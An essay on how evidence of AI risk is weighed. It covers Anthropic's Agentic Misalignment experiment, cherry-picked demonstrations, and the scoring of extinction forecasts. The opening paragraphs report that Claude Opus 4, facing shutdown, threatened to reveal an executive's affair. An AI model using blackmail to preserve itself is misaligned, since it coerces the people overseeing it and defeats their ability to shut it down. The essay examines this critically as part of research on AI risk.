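In June 2025, Anthropic published a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. In its best-known experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers said that they had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

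A further test counts somewhat against the possible objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious story. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may be inaccurate. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it to studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. Those studies also relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the apes' behaviour.

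Choosing which demonstrations to show can mislead an audience even when every demonstration is genuine. Suppose a model does something alarming in 2% of the scenarios researchers invent. If they try 50, the chance of finding at least one alarming case is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). People who see only that case will imagine that the model always behaves this way. Researchers who want to frighten their colleagues can keep looking until they find something, and a company that wants to reassure its staff can stop early.

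To bring felt risk closer to the evidence, a company could present each demonstration with the number of scenarios tried and a random sample of the uneventful ones, chosen by someone outside the team. Anthropic did part of this by reporting rates for 16 models from several developers and releasing its code. Nobody appears to have measured how demonstrations affect developers' worry or how long the effect lasts.

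### Estimates that nobody can score

None of this scoring works for human extinction, the outcome behind the most alarming estimates, because nobody would be left to do the scoring if it happened. Low estimates will therefore look better whenever anyone can check them. If humanity survives the decade, someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and someone who said 10% gets 0.01.

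Ten safe years would also provide very little evidence about which view is right. Someone who began by thinking the 1% and 10% views equally plausible should then favour the 1% view by only 52 to 48.

People may not mean the same thing by such numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. It also reports that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear the same figure as if an aircraft maker had warned that one flight in ten will crash.

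The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that forecasters' short-term accuracy is so far limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had answers by the time of the analysis, and accuracy on those had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks, including extinction. More answers are due in 2030 and could still reveal a pattern.

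Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters. The institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together those figures imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is soon enough to check the forecast. But panellists most often expected such an event to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Someone could predict those well and still be badly wrong about whether AI will escape human control. Some panellists also expected early disasters to lead to new protections, which would make larger disasters less likely.

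Forecasters can also state in advance how they would react to evidence. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, given several hypothetical test results. When a real result arrives, anyone can see whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would. This checks their consistency but not their accuracy. Alexander also points out that a forecast of what will happen if a condition holds is not a forecast of what the condition causes. Catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where companies pause, for example, because companies pause when they have seen something frightening. To study such forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position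 with one thing changed.

The expert panel has also tried using its own later vote to settle vague questions. It asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as probabilities. The blogger titotal objected that respondents had probably misread the question, and that it mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who is 70% sure progress will be slow, and trusts the panel to recognise it, might answer 95% if they give the most likely vote, or 70% if they average over the futures where progress is slow and where it isn't. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. A later vote also couldn't settle a question about extinction.

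The remaining option is to break the estimate into steps, as Carlsmith did in 2021, and check forecasts of the early ones against what happens, such as when AI will be able to run a company's research or whether a model will evade its monitors outside a test. A developer whose early forecasts keep proving too optimistic has good reason to raise their final risk estimate. However, the last steps remain guesses, and multiplying the probabilities can mislead. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, which is too low if the steps tend to come true together.
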